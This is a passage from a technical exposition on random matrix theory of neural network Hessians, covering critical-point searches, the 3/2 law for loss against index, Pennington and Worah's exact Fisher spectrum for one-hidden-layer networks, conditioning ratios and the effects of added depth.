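Newton-MR did much worse on nonlinear networks. Frye and colleagues applied it to an autoencoder with hidden layers of 8 and 16 Swish units, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The training data were 10,000 MNIST digits reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. After 500 steps, 14 of 100 runs had a squared gradient norm below 10⁻⁸, the cut-off for an approximate critical point. Another 28 ended in a gradient-flat region, and the rest reached neither. An earlier version of the paper, by Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020),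 also counted 14 successes with a stricter cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰.

They measure flatness by the relative error r left after solving for the Newton step as well as possible. It is near 0 when the step can cancel the gradient and near 1 when almost the whole gradient lies in the Hessian's kernel. Of the 100 runs, 99 passed through a point where r exceeded 0.5, and 89 through one where it exceeded 0.9. One run ended at an almost exactly gradient-flat point with a squared gradient norm of 2 × 10⁻⁵. This was smaller than any value during ordinary training, so a gradient that is small compared with those in training does not prove that a point is critical.

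These flat regions did not arise simply from having too many parameters. The autoencoder had about 550 parameters and 160,000 effective examples, so φ was about 0.003. At this ratio, H0 is not guaranteed to have zero eigenvalues, but a Hessian can have eigenvalues close to zero for other reasons. Keeping φ below 1 therefore did not rule out the problem in Pennington and Bahri's survey.

Frye and colleagues then plotted loss against index at the flattest point of each run. They got the familiar upward-bending curve, with no minima at high loss, even though most of the points were not critical. The approximate critical points were not on this curve. They had the same loss as a network that always outputs the average image, and their index was low but not zero.

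A classifier trained on the same small images gave similar results. A third network was trained to memorise random labels for 50 images of zeros and ones, a task closer to Pennington and Bahri's. Here 33 of 50 runs failed to reach the cut-off, and the relation between loss and index looked different. One of the approximate critical points was a poor local minimum with loss ln 2, the loss from assigning equal probability to both labels.

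### The evidence for the 3/2 law

These findings weaken the survey but don't refute it. Pennington and Bahri's cut-off of 10⁻⁶ falls in the middle of the range in which Frye and colleagues found gradient-flat and otherwise unconverged points, so some of the accepted points were probably not true critical points. Frye and colleagues suggest that this may account for part of the mismatch between the predicted and measured indices. But they did not repeat the original experiment. They used other activation functions, deeper networks and a different search method, and did not fit an exponent.

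The curve from false critical points is also less damaging to the 3/2 law than it may seem. With the loss on the vertical axis and the index on the horizontal one, the law reads

ε − ε_c ∝ α^(2/3),

which is steep at first and then flattens. That is the opposite of an upward bend. In the first model at φ = 1/2, the curve changes from one shape to the other at an index of about 0.013, or six to seven negative eigenvalues among 512. The upward bend therefore belongs to larger indices, and reproducing it at false critical points does not reproduce the 3/2 law. It does show that a rising curve of loss against index can be a property of ordinary points on the loss surface.

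This is a more serious problem for Dauphin and colleagues, whose evidence was the overall relation between index and error. Their paper reports no cut-off, and Frye and colleagues found too little detail in it to repeat the experiment exactly. Frye and colleagues also note that the paper's saddle-free Newton method seems to have stopped at a gradient norm of about 1, only ten times smaller than during training. The method may have improved the loss, as Dauphin and colleagues reported, without ending at a critical point.

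Small errors in the Hessian also matter most for the 3/2 law. When many eigenvalues are close to zero, rounding can change their signs, so Frye and colleagues counted an eigenvalue as negative only if it was below −10⁻⁵. In a network with 512 parameters, a handful of wrongly counted eigenvalues could change a small index by a factor of several. The remaining evidence for the 3/2 law is a fit to points that may not all be critical points, and many other models share the same exponent. The true critical points may still follow the law, and Frye and colleagues allow that they may also follow the broader upward curve. Neither Pennington and Bahri nor Dauphin and colleagues appear to have published a reply.

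### Newer searches and exact counts

More recent search methods treat degenerate critical points, whose Hessians have zero eigenvalues, as the normal case. *A Stochastic Algorithm for Searching Saddle Points with Convergence Guarantee* (2025) tests its method on a linear network with highly degenerate saddles. *Convergence of high-index saddle dynamics for degenerate saddle points on critical manifolds* (2026) uses a two-layer network with six neurons and constructs a continuous family of saddles by splitting a neuron into copies. Both papers demonstrate their methods on saddles prepared in advance and don't sample critical points across energies, so they can't replace the 2017 survey.

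Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues found channels in loss landscapes along which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly, while the output weights of two neurons grow towards plus and minus infinity and their input weights become equal. A search that stops wherever the gradient is small enough could end in such a channel, although the loss has no minimum there at finite weights.

*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) avoids numerical cut-offs by using an exact analytical count of critical points for phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their signs or phases. In the case it examines, critical points concentrate in a well-defined band of energies, and their Hessians have a small but nonzero fraction of negative eigenvalues. This makes low-index saddles at particular energies more credible in at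 least one learning problem. However, phase retrieval is much simpler than a network with a wide hidden layer, and the result does not test the 3/2 exponent or the formula ½(1 − φ)².

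## The exact Fisher spectrum of a network with one hidden layer

Under squared loss, the Fisher matrix is the same as H0. Pennington and Bahri assumed that H0 had the spectrum of a Wishart matrix because its real structure was hard to handle. Pennington and Worah calculated the spectrum from that real structure, for the same kind of network with random weights. Their formula is exact in the limit of infinite width. Even with unlimited data, it gives widely spread eigenvalues, whereas those of a Wishart matrix would all be equal. It also relates the smallest eigenvalues to the shape of the activation function.

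### The setting

The network computes ŷ = W2·f(W1x), where W1 and W2 are n × n weight matrices and the activation function f acts on each hidden unit separately. Pennington and Worah assume the following:

1. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers.
2. The weights are independent normal numbers with mean zero and variance 1/n.
3. The network has equally many inputs, hidden units and outputs.
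4. The loss is the squared error, averaged over the whole input distribution, which amounts to unlimited data.
5. The average of f(x) over a standard normal x is zero.

The plain ReLU violates the fifth assumption because its average is positive, but subtracting a suitable constant from it satisfies the assumption. A nonzero average adds a small number of very large eigenvalues. *Approximating Simple ReLU Networks based on Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information* (Ho, Takeishi and Takeuchi, 2025) gives the largest as approximately (2d + 1)/4π for the output weights of a ReLU network with d inputs.

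Unlike in Pennington and Bahri's model, the number of examples is infinite from the start, so the capacity ratio φ is zero, and every entry of the matrix comes from the network. But the calculation covers only H0, which does not include the network's prediction errors, so it gives no index or threshold energy.

### The moment method

The k-th moment of a spectrum, mk, is the average of λᵏ over the eigenvalues. It equals the trace of the matrix's k-th power divided by the matrix size, so one can calculate it from the entries without knowing a single eigenvalue. The moments give the Stieltjes transform through the series

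G(z) = 1/z + m1/z² + m2/z³ + …,

and the inversion formula then gives the density.

The second moment of WWᵀ, where W is an n × n matrix with independent normal entries of variance 1/n, shows how this works. It is the average of

(1/n) Σ Wik·Wjk·Wjl·Wil

over all i, j, k and l. An entry that appears only once in a product makes the product average to zero, so a term survives only if i = j or k = l. In each case there are about n³ surviving terms with an average of 1/n², which contribute 1 after the division by n. The second moment is therefore 2. The same kind of counting gives 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on for the successive moments. These are the Catalan numbers, and they are the moments of the Marchenko–Pastur law with φ = 1 and σ = 1, which runs from 0 to 4.

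The Fisher matrix needs more bookkeeping because its rows and columns belong to two layers. It has a two-by-two block structure,

H0 = (H11, H12; H12ᵀ, H22),

where H11 links pairs of first-layer weights, H22 links pairs of second-layer weights, and H12 links weights from different layers. The trace of its d-th power is a sum over all 2^d sequences of ones and twos, each of which prescribes a product of blocks.

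### The linear network

For f(x) = x, the sum has a short answer. Divided by n², the trace of H0^d tends to

Σ (d choose k)·C(d−k)·C(k), summed over k from 0 to d,

where C(k) is the k-th Catalan number. The first three values are 2, 6 and 22. Since H0 has 2n² eigenvalues, its moments are half as large: 1, 3 and 11.

The same sum gives the moments of a + b, where a and b are independent random numbers that follow the Marchenko–Pastur law on [0, 4]. The network explains why. Small changes dW1 and dW2 change the product W2W1 by

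W2·dW1 + dW2·W1.

In suitable coordinates, this map splits into n² separate pieces, one for each pair of an eigenvalue a of W2W2ᵀ and an eigenvalue b of W1ᵀW1. Each piece contributes the eigenvalues a + b and 0 to H0.

Half of the eigenvalues are therefore exactly zero, and the other half spread over [0, 8]. As a share of all eigenvalues, the density is 1/(2π), or about 0.16, at points just above zero. It falls to 0.05 at 4 and reaches zero at 8. The upper tail is very thin because a + b is close to 8 only if a and b are both close to 4. Pennington and Worah give the whole curve in terms of elliptic integrals, and it closely matches simulated networks of width 128.

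The zero eigenvalues come from a symmetry of the weights. For any invertible n × n matrix G, replacing W1 by GW1 and W2 by W2G⁻¹ leaves the product W2W1 unchanged, so every output stays the same. Since G has n² entries, the outputs don't change along n² independent directions, half of the 2n² in parameter space. The two-weight network of the first section is the case n = 1.

This result is inconsistent with the Wishart model, which puts every eigenvalue at the mean when φ = 0. Even without sampling noise, half of the linear network's eigenvalues are zero and some are eight times the mean.

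Each eigenvalue of one matrix is paired with each eigenvalue of the other, so they add like ordinary independent random numbers. Assuming free independence would give the wrong answer here too, because the two R-transforms would then sum to 2/(1 − g) and the nonzero eigenvalues would lie between 0.17 and 5.83.

### How a nonlinearity enters

With a nonlinear f, the entries of H0 are no longer polynomials in the weights, and the simple counting fails. A year earlier, Pennington and Worah had solved this problem for a simpler matrix in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*. They took Y = f(WX), the hidden-layer outputs for a dataset X, and calculated the spectrum of YYᵀ/m, where m is the number of examples. The dimensions of W and X grow together at fixed ratios, so the number of examples per input dimension stays finite.

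Each term in the expansion of a moment can be drawn as a polygon, with a corner for each index and an edge for each entry of Y. When two indices coincide, their corners merge and the polygon splits into loops that share that corner. In the limit, only figures made of loops joined at single corners matter, and each loop contributes a separate factor. A loop with two edges is an entry multiplied by itself, so its factor is the average of f². The entries in a longer loop are all different and only weakly dependent, and the leading part of that dependence involves f only through its average slope.

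As a result, two numbers describe the activation function completely. For a standard normal x they are

η = average of f(x)²,

ζ = (average of f′(x))².

(This η is not the step size of gradient descent.) The Stieltjes transform then solves a quartic equation whose coefficients depend on η, ζ and the two ratios of dimensions. If f is linear, η = ζ and the quartic becomes the cubic that Dupic and Pérez Castillo found for products of Gaussian matrices. If ζ = 0, as when f is |x| minus its average, the result is the Marchenko–Pastur law.

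Activation functions with ζ = 0 seemed to preserve the spectrum of random data. When Pennington and Worah simulated ten-layer networks, the spectrum after the tenth layer approached the prediction for the first as the width grew, but only when ζ was zero. They conjectured that the same convergence occurs for any number of layers when ζ = 0.

Benigni and Péché (2019), in *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*, proved both the formula and, for bounded functions, the conjecture. They also showed that the entries of W and X need not be normal, as long as very large values are rare enough. Their proof requires the activation function to be analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point. This includes tanh, the sigmoid and a smooth version of the ReLU, but not the ReLU itself. The proof also concerns YYᵀ, so it supports the method behind the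 Fisher calculation but does not prove the Fisher theorem.

According to Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, the overall eigenvalue density of almost every known model of this kind behaves as if f were a linear function plus independent noise. *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices* (2024) investigates how far this "linear plus chaos" behaviour extends when W and X have more structure.

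### The Fisher theorem

The Fisher matrix contains derivatives of the hidden units as well as their outputs, so it needs a third number:

η′ = average of f′(x)².

The linear-plus-noise picture gives a shorter derivation of the theorem than the original proof. The entries of the second-layer block H22 are average products of hidden-unit outputs. This average is about η for a unit paired with itself and about ζ(w·w′) for two different units with incoming weight vectors w and w′. Multiplying the linear network's H22 by ζ gives the same off-diagonal entries, but diagonal entries of about ζ instead of η. H22 is therefore approximately ζ times its linear counterpart plus η − ζ times the identity.

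The first-layer block H11 contains average products of slopes, which are η′ for a unit paired with itself and ζ for two different units. H11 is therefore ζ times its linear counterpart plus (η′ − ζ) times the identity, and H12 is ζ times its linear counterpart. The remaining differences are too small to affect the limiting density.

The linear network splits into n² pieces of two eigenvalues each, and adding multiples of the identity to the two layers' blocks does not disturb that split. With p = η′ − ζ and q = η − ζ, each piece becomes a 2 × 2 matrix with rows

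(p + ζa, ζ√(ab)) and (ζ√(ab), q + ζb),

where a and b are again independent and follow the Marchenko–Pastur law on [0, 4]. The limiting spectrum of the Fisher matrix is the distribution of the two eigenvalues of this small random matrix. As a formula, the theorem says that

G(z) = ½ ∫∫ (2z − p − q − ζ(a + b)) / ((z − p)(z − q) − ζa(z − q) − ζb(z − p)) dμ(a)dμ(b),

where μ is the Marchenko–Pastur law for a and b. Pennington and Worah state the same double integral in shifted variables. They proved it by the moment method, extending the counting of loops to the block structure.

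Rescaling the error function erf, a smooth S-shaped curve, so that η = 1 gives η′ = 1.226 and ζ = 0.914. At a = b = 1, the small matrix has rows (1.226, 0.914) and (0.914, 1), and its eigenvalues are about 2.03 and 0.19. For a linear function, p and q are zero, and the eigenvalues are a + b and 0, as before.

### Edges and spikes

The small matrix also gives the edges of the spectrum. Its lower eigenvalue always lies between η − ζ and η′ − ζ, and its upper eigenvalue lies above η′ − ζ. Half of the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix are therefore squeezed into an interval of length η′ − η at the bottom of the spectrum. The largest eigenvalue occurs at a = b = 4 and equals

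½(η + η′ + 6ζ + √((η′ − η)² + 64ζ²)).

The table uses Pennington and Worah's constants for four activation functions, all scaled so that η = 1. The last is a quadratic function that they derived as the best by a measure of conditioning explained below.

| Activation | η′ | ζ | Lower half of eigenvalues | Upper half of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | all 0 | 0 to 8 |
| erf | 1.226 | 0.914 | 0.086 to 0.312 | 0.312 to 7.51 |
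| Shifted ReLU | 1.467 | 0.733 | 0.267 to 0.733 | 0.733 to 6.38 |
| Optimal quadratic | 1.923 | 0.077 | 0.923 to 1.231 | 1.846 to 2.247 |

For the quadratic function, a gap separates the two halves. Such a gap appears whenever ζ is less than a quarter of η′ − η.

In Pennington and Worah's formula, the density has two spikes, at η − ζ and η′ − ζ. Near η − ζ, the distance of an eigenvalue from the spike is proportional to b, and the density of b grows like 1/√b near zero. The density of the Fisher matrix therefore grows without limit at the spike, as one over the square root of the distance, but the share of eigenvalues exactly at the spike is zero. The second spike has the same form, with a in place of b. Pennington and Worah describe the spikes as delta-function peaks, which would mean that a positive fraction of the eigenvalues takes exactly these values. This is true only in the linear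 case, where the two spikes merge into one delta function that holds the n² zero eigenvalues.

### Why the smallest eigenvalue is positive

The lower edge η − ζ is zero only for a linear function. To see this, one expands f in Hermite polynomials, which play the role for a normal variable that sines and cosines play for a periodic signal:

f(x) = f1·x + f2·(x² − 1)/√2 + ….

There is no constant term because the average of f is zero. The three constants are sums over the coefficients:

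η = f1² + f2² + f3² + …,

η′ = f1² + 2f2² + 3f3² + …,

ζ = f1².

Hence η − ζ = f2² + f3² + …, which is positive unless f is a straight line. The sums also imply ζ ≤ η ≤ η′.

For normally distributed inputs, η − ζ is the mean squared error of the best linear fit to f. This error is 8.6% of the variance of f for the erf function and 26.7% for the shifted ReLU. Weight changes that do not affect a linear network's outputs still change a nonlinear network's outputs, but only through the part of f that the linear fit misses. If that part is small, the curvature in those n² directions is small too.

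The theorem concerns the limiting density, so the spectrum can contain exact zeros as long as their share vanishes as n grows. An ordinary ReLU network has n zero eigenvalues, one for each hidden unit, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. These zeros make up 1/(2n) of the spectrum.

The conclusion also depends on the number of outputs. In *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025) studied networks with a single output. They calculated the Hessian at the point where a "student" network has the same weights as the "teacher" network it is meant to imitate. The errors are zero there, so the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix. For the activation x + εx², where ε is a constant, and equal numbers N of inputs and hidden units, they found N(N − 1)/2 zero eigenvalues.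 With N = 100, almost half of the eigenvalues (4,950 of 10,100) are zero, although the activation is nonlinear.

These zeros arise because the network can compute only quadratic functions of its input and has about twice as many weights as it needs to specify one. With n outputs, there are about n³/2 coefficients to specify and only 2n² weights, so there is no surplus. When Couto and colleagues used an error function as the activation, the single-output Hessian had no zero eigenvalues in any of their numerical tests.

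Benigni and Paquette found a matching result for the same kind of network. With the activation x²/2, equal numbers of inputs and hidden units, and output weights of +1 or −1, unlimited data would give the same limiting spectrum as Pennington and Worah's linear network. Half the eigenvalues would be zero, and the other half would be distributed like a + b. Here the zeros occur because the products xixj and xjxi are equal. With the same output weights, an activation with higher-order terms in its Hermite expansion shifts the whole spectrum upwards, away from zero.

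### The conditioning ratio

Gradient descent works best when the eigenvalues are close together. Pennington and Worah measure this by m2/m1², which is 1 if all eigenvalues are equal and grows with their relative spread. The first two moments are

m1 = (η + η′)/2 and m2 = (η² + η′² + 4ζ²)/2.

The second table compares this ratio with the more usual condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

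| Activation | m1 | m2 | m2/m1² | Largest / smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 3 | 3 | infinite |
| erf | 1.113 | 2.92 | 2.36 | 87 |
| Shifted ReLU | 1.234 | 2.65 | 1.74 | 24 |
| Optimal quadratic | 1.462 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 2.4 |

Among all functions with mean zero, the linear one has the highest ratio, and the lowest belongs to

f(x) = (x + √6·(x² − 1))/√13.

Only one thirteenth of this function's variance is linear. Its ratio is 21/19, and no function can reach 1, which would require all the eigenvalues to be equal. Equal eigenvalues require both ζ = 0 and η′ = η (the same average curvature in both layers), but η′ = η holds only for linear functions, for which ζ is as large as possible. Pennington and Worah warn that the optimal function grows so quickly for large inputs that training might be unstable.

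They concluded that linear networks are worse conditioned than any nonlinear network. This is correct by their ratio, but much of the difference comes from the linear network's zero eigenvalues. These do not slow training, because the gradient has no component along a direction in which no output changes. The linear network's nonzero eigenvalues have a mean of 2 and a second moment of 6, which gives a ratio of 1.5, lower than for erf or the shifted ReLU. The condition number is better evidence that the linear network is poorly conditioned, since even its nonzero eigenvalues extend down to zero in the limit.

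*Better NTK Conditioning* (2023) supports the general conclusion for the ReLU. It finds that the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network has a smaller condition number than that of a linear network, because the ReLU increases the angles between similar inputs. It proves that this advantage extends to deep networks when the dataset consists of two examples separated by a small angle.

### One step of gradient descent

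To test the ratio, Pennington and Worah measured how much a single gradient step can reduce the loss. They drew random weights for a teacher network of width 128, generated 2^17 inputs, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the teacher's outputs. The student started with the teacher's weights, so its only errors came from the noise. They then chose the step size that lowered the loss most.

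They repeated this for erf functions of varying steepness and for shifted leaky ReLUs, which have a second slope for negative inputs. As they varied the steepness or the slope, the reduction in the loss closely followed the predicted ratio m2/m1². For erf(cx), the predicted ratio falls from 2.36 at c = 1 to about 1.51 near c = 5, then rises towards 2 as the function approaches a step. This turning point makes the agreement more convincing than it would be if both curves rose steadily.

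However, the experiment was set up in a way that makes the relation almost inevitable. For a gradient g and a Hessian H, the best single step lowers a quadratic loss by

½(gᵀg)²/(gᵀHg).

When the errors are pure noise, the average of ggᵀ is proportional to H0, and H is almost equal to H0 because the errors are tiny. The numerator is then proportional to m1² and the denominator to m2. With the experiment's settings, the formula predicts a reduction of about 0.0164·m1²/m2. This gives 0.011 and 0.014 for the best functions in the two families, close to the largest reductions on their graphs, which are about 0.010 and 0.013.

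The experiment is therefore a good check that the limiting moments already hold at width 128, but weaker evidence for the paper's suggestion that the theory can predict the training efficiency of actual networks. The noise has one component per effective example, and there are 512 times as many effective examples as parameters, so even a perfect fit could remove only about 0.2% of the loss. After the first step, the remaining errors also lie mostly along directions with small eigenvalues, and m2/m1² is insensitive to these.

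Couto and colleagues examined this later stage. They started linear students close to their teachers and trained them for longer. The loss first fell quickly, then declined exponentially at a rate of twice the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. By this rule, the shifted ReLU, whose lower edge is 0.267, should eventually train about three times as fast as erf, whose lower edge is 0.086, at the same step size.

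### Finite width and finite data

The spectra of simulated networks converge slowly to the formula at small eigenvalues, which for erf are those between 0 and 0.5, a range that contains both spikes. The linear-plus-noise picture suggests a reason, because the terms it neglects typically change an eigenvalue by order 1/√n. At width 128 this is about 0.09, roughly as large as the lower edge of the spectrum, 0.086. These terms change m1 and m2 much less, which is why the one-step experiment could succeed at a width where the lower end of the spectrum had not yet converged.

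The assumption of unlimited data is easier to remove. Benigni and Paquette let the number of examples grow in proportion to the number of parameters and calculated the spectrum of the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the examples' output gradients. This kernel has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Fisher matrix, up to scaling. They found that the network's structure determines the spectrum for unlimited data, and the finite sample then spreads that spectrum in the same way that sampling noise spreads the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix.

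Pennington and Bahri's Wishart matrix is the special case in which all eigenvalues would be equal with unlimited data. They are unequal for the networks in the table, which affects the threshold energy ε_c. At small φ, the lower edge of H0 is near its mean eigenvalue in the Wishart model, but the exact calculation gives 22% of the mean for the shifted ReLU and 8% for erf. If the weights at a critical point resemble random ones, H1 would therefore need to be much smaller than in the Wishart model before all negative eigenvalues disappear.

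### Random and trained weights

That proviso was the reviewers' main concern when Pennington and Worah submitted the paper to NeurIPS 2018. The first reviewer was very impressed with the result, but expected the weights to stop being normally distributed very soon after training began, as some structure emerged and their mean moved away from zero. The second recommended acceptance but thought the paper's value was limited because it didn't try to generalise the theorem or simulate what happens when its assumptions fail. The third found the experiments too narrow and asked whether the method could be used to study momentum or Adam, a widely used training method that adapts the step size for each parameter.

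Neither the published experiments nor the later rigorous work resolves these objections. Even the one-step test starts from random weights. Benigni and Péché note that training makes the weights of different layers depend on one another, a correlation that "does not seem to be tractable yet" with random matrix theory.

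## What changes in the algebra when layers are added

Pennington and Bahri calculated spectra only for networks with one hidden layer, but they expected their method to work in principle for any architecture. The method requires the spectrum of H0, the spectrum of H1, and free independence between the two. A second hidden layer changes all three, even while the weights are still random.

### Derivatives layer by layer

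In this section, L is the number of weight matrices instead of the loss, so a network with one hidden layer has L = 2. Each layer has n units. The activations are

x(k) = f(W(k)·x(k−1)), starting from the input x(0) = x,

and the output is W(L)·x(L−1). A small change dW(k) in one weight matrix changes the output by

B(k)·dW(k)·x(k−1), where B(k) = W(L)·D(L−1)·W(L−1)···W(k+1)·D(k).

The diagonal matrix D(k) holds the slopes f′ of the units in layer k, and B(L) is the identity. The derivative of an output with respect to a weight is therefore an entry of B(k), which contains the later weights, times an activation, which depends on the earlier ones. Each layer has random weights on only one side when L = 2, but the middle layers have them on both sides when L ≥ 3.

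Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, write the neural tangent kernel of a linear network as a sum of Kronecker products, one for each layer. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and data are plentiful, the nonzero eigenvalues of H0 are those of

W2W2ᵀ ⊗ I + I ⊗ W1ᵀW1 for L = 2,

W3W2W2ᵀW3ᵀ ⊗ I + W3W3ᵀ ⊗ W1ᵀW1 + I ⊗ W1ᵀW2ᵀW2W1 for L = 3,

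where ⊗ is the Kronecker product and I the identity. The two terms for L = 2 share eigenvectors, so their eigenvalues simply add, which is why Pennington and Worah's linear network has eigenvalues a + b. For L = 3 the terms generally have different eigenvectors, because W3W2W2ᵀW3ᵀ and W3W3ᵀ do. The spectrum then also depends on how the weight matrices line up with one another.

### The residual term with three weight matrices

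For the linear network ŷ = W3W2W1x, changing all three matrices at once gives the output the second-order terms

W3·dW2·dW1·x + dW3·W2·dW1·x + dW3·dW2·W1·x.

H1 comes from multiplying these by the errors and averaging over the examples. It has one block for each pair of layers, so L(L − 1)/2 blocks and their transposes. Let Ω be the average of exᵀ, the n × n covariance of errors and inputs. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann give the blocks for any depth. For L = 2 and L = 3 they contain the following matrices:

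| Network | Pair of layers | Contents of the H1 block |
|---|---|---|
| L = 2 | 1 and 2 | Ω |
| L = 3 | 1 and 2 | W3ᵀΩ |
| L = 3 | 1 and 3 | Kronecker product of W2 and Ω |
| L = 3 | 2 and 3 | ΩW1ᵀ |

In a linear network with one hidden layer, H1 depends on the weights only through the errors. If the errors are independent noise, as Pennington and Bahri assume, H0 and H1 have no weights in common. With two hidden layers, H0 and H1 both depend on all three weight matrices, even if the errors are independent noise.

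A network with one unit per layer shows the sharing. Take weights w1 = 1, w2 = 2 and w3 = 3, an input of 1 and a target of 5, so the output is 6 and the error is 1. The first derivatives of the output are (6, 3, 2), and H0 has the single nonzero eigenvalue 49. H1 has rows (0, 3, 2), (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0), so its nonzero entries are the weights. Its eigenvalues are about 4.11, −0.91 and −3.20. They still sum to zero, but they no longer come in pairs ±λ as they do with one hidden layer. In a wide linear network, the histogram of H1's eigenvalues remains nearly symmetric because the trace of any odd power of H1 grows only like n, while the number of eigenvalues grows like n².

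### A test of free independence

Shared weights don't prove that free independence fails, but one of its simplest consequences is easy to check. If H0 and H1 are freely independent, then

τ(H0·H1²) = τ(H0)·τ(H1²),

where τ is the average eigenvalue in the limit of large n. Suppose that the weights are independent normal numbers of variance 1/n, that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and that Ω is independent of the weights. Let ω be the mean squared singular value of Ω. For L = 2, both sides equal ω.

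For L = 3, the right-hand side is 2ω. On the left, H1² turns a change dW1 into

dW1·ΩᵀW3W3ᵀΩ + W2ᵀW2·dW1·ΩᵀΩ

within the first layer, and the first layer's block of H0 then multiplies this by W2ᵀW3ᵀW3W2. In the second term, W2ᵀW2 effectively occurs twice, and τ((W2ᵀW2)²) is 2, not 1. The first layer therefore contributes 3ω, where free independence would give 2ω. The second and third layers contribute 4ω and 3ω, and the blocks that link layers add another 4ω. Dividing the total by the number of layers gives 14ω/3, more than twice the value for free independence. H1 is concentrated in directions where H0 is large as well, since both are large where the shared weight matrices are large.

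H0 and H1 are not perfectly free in the network with L = 2 either. When Ω is Gaussian, τ(H0·H1²·H0·H1²) is 5ω², while free independence would give 4ω². With more layers, the failure is larger and appears in a simpler average.

Jacot and colleagues found in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* that H0 and H1 are orthogonal, which is the opposite departure from free independence. Their theorem applies to deep networks, but it fixes the number of examples while the hidden layers become infinitely wide. With 100 examples, one output, L = 3 and 10,000 units in each hidden layer, their bounds imply that H0 has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues and H1 at most 4 million, out of more than 100 million. These ranks are low enough for the two matrices to be orthogonal. In Pennington and Bahri's limit, the number of examples grows with the width, so the ranks are not automatically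 this low relative to the number of parameters.

### Why the formula for H1 no longer applies

In the refined ReLU model, each hidden unit has its own piece of H1, built from a product of errors and inputs. With L = 3, the block for layers 1 and 2 is a product of three factors instead of two: weights, errors and inputs. The block for layers 1 and 3 is a Kronecker product, and its singular values are each singular value of W2 multiplied by each singular value of Ω. The blocks also overlap, because the weights in W2 belong to two of them, and these weights connect every unit of the first hidden layer with every unit of the second. H1 therefore no longer splits into independent pieces, and its eigenvalues are not the singular values of any single product.

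Adding layers also increases the variance of the eigenvalues of H1, which is (L − 1)ω under the assumptions of the test above, while the mean eigenvalue of H0 stays at 1. The same covariance of errors and inputs thus produces more negative curvature in a deeper network. If everything else in the model stayed the same, this would lower the threshold energy.

Smooth activation functions add blocks on the diagonal of H1. With one hidden layer, each hidden unit with outgoing weights v contributes the average of

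(e·v)·f″(w·x)·xxᵀ,

which vanishes for a ReLU away from its kink. In a deeper network, two units of the first hidden layer also interact with each other, because both feed the same units in the second layer and those units respond along a curve. Only the last layer's diagonal block remains zero, since the output is linear in the last weights.

The diagonal blocks also allow the eigenvalues of H1 to have a nonzero sum. In both of Pennington and Bahri's models, the mean eigenvalue of the Hessian is the same at every energy. With smooth units the mean can change, and Jacot and colleagues derive how the trace of H1 evolves during training in their limit. Independent errors with mean zero would largely cancel in this trace, so the change depends on the part of the errors that the model leaves out.

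### Products of random weight matrices

The matrices B(k) and the activations of a linear network contain products of weight matrices. For a product of several independent square Gaussian matrices with entries of variance 1/n, Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, derive the exact density of the squared singular values. It is known as the Fuss–Catalan law and replaces the Marchenko–Pastur law of a single matrix. With L factors, the squared singular values reach up to

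(L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L.

The eigenvalues have mean 1 and second moment L + 1, so m2/m1² is also L + 1. Near zero their density grows like x^(−L/(L+1)), so a larger share of them lies close to zero as L increases. The last column of the table comes from integrating this density.

| Matrices multiplied | m2/m1² | Largest squared singular value | Share below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6% |
| 2 | 3 | 6.75 | 17% |
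| 3 | 4 | 9.48 | 27% |

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, used these products to study how a change in the input spreads through a deep network. They relied on the S-transform. The S-transform of a product of freely independent matrices is the product of their S-transforms, just as the R-transform of a sum is the sum of their R-transforms. When the number of layers L is large, the upper edge of a linear network's spectrum grows like 2.72·L. In a ReLU network half the units are inactive, and m2/m1² rises to 2L + 1 when the weight variance is 2/n, which keeps the average signal size constant.

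The spread of the singular values depends on the choice of weights as well as on depth. If every weight matrix is a random rotation, all singular values of a linear network's product are 1, however many layers it has. Rotations only partly remove the spread in a ReLU network, where the variance of the squared singular values still equals the number of layers, L. In suitably scaled networks with S-shaped units such as tanh, rotations can keep the singular values close to 1, and Pennington and colleagues found that such networks learned orders of magnitude faster than networks without this property. Gaussian weights, which Pennington and Bahri assume, are therefore an unfavourable choice for deep networks.

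Changing φ in a Marchenko–Pastur law cannot reproduce the spectrum of a product of two matrices. The law has m2/m1² = 1 + φ, so φ = 2 matches the product's mean and variance. But with that φ, half of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the rest lie between 0.17 and 5.83. The true density has no exact zeros and no gap, and it ends at 6.75. The two laws therefore disagree most at the ends of the spectrum, which matter most for the index and the step size.

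H0 is harder still, because it is a sum over layers and each layer contributes products of different lengths. For the linear network with random weights and plentiful data, a fraction (L − 1)/L of its eigenvalues is zero. The rest have

m2/m1² = (L + 1)²(L + 2)/(12L),

which follows from adding up the second moments of the layers' terms. This gives 1.5 for one hidden layer, 2.2 for two and 12.1 for nine. The growth is eventually quadratic in L, faster than for any single product of weight matrices.

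### Which assumptions fail, and why

Training breaks the assumption of independent weights at any depth, but this matters more in a deep network. Suppose a linear network has two units per layer and every weight matrix has a strong direction with singular value 2 and a weak direction with singular value 1. For L = 2, the nonzero eigenvalues of H0 are 8, 5, 5 and 2, however the two matrices are oriented. For L = 3, they depend on orientation. They are 48, 21, 21 and 3 if the strong direction of each matrix feeds the strong direction of the next, and 24, 12, 12 and 9 if it feeds the weak direction instead.

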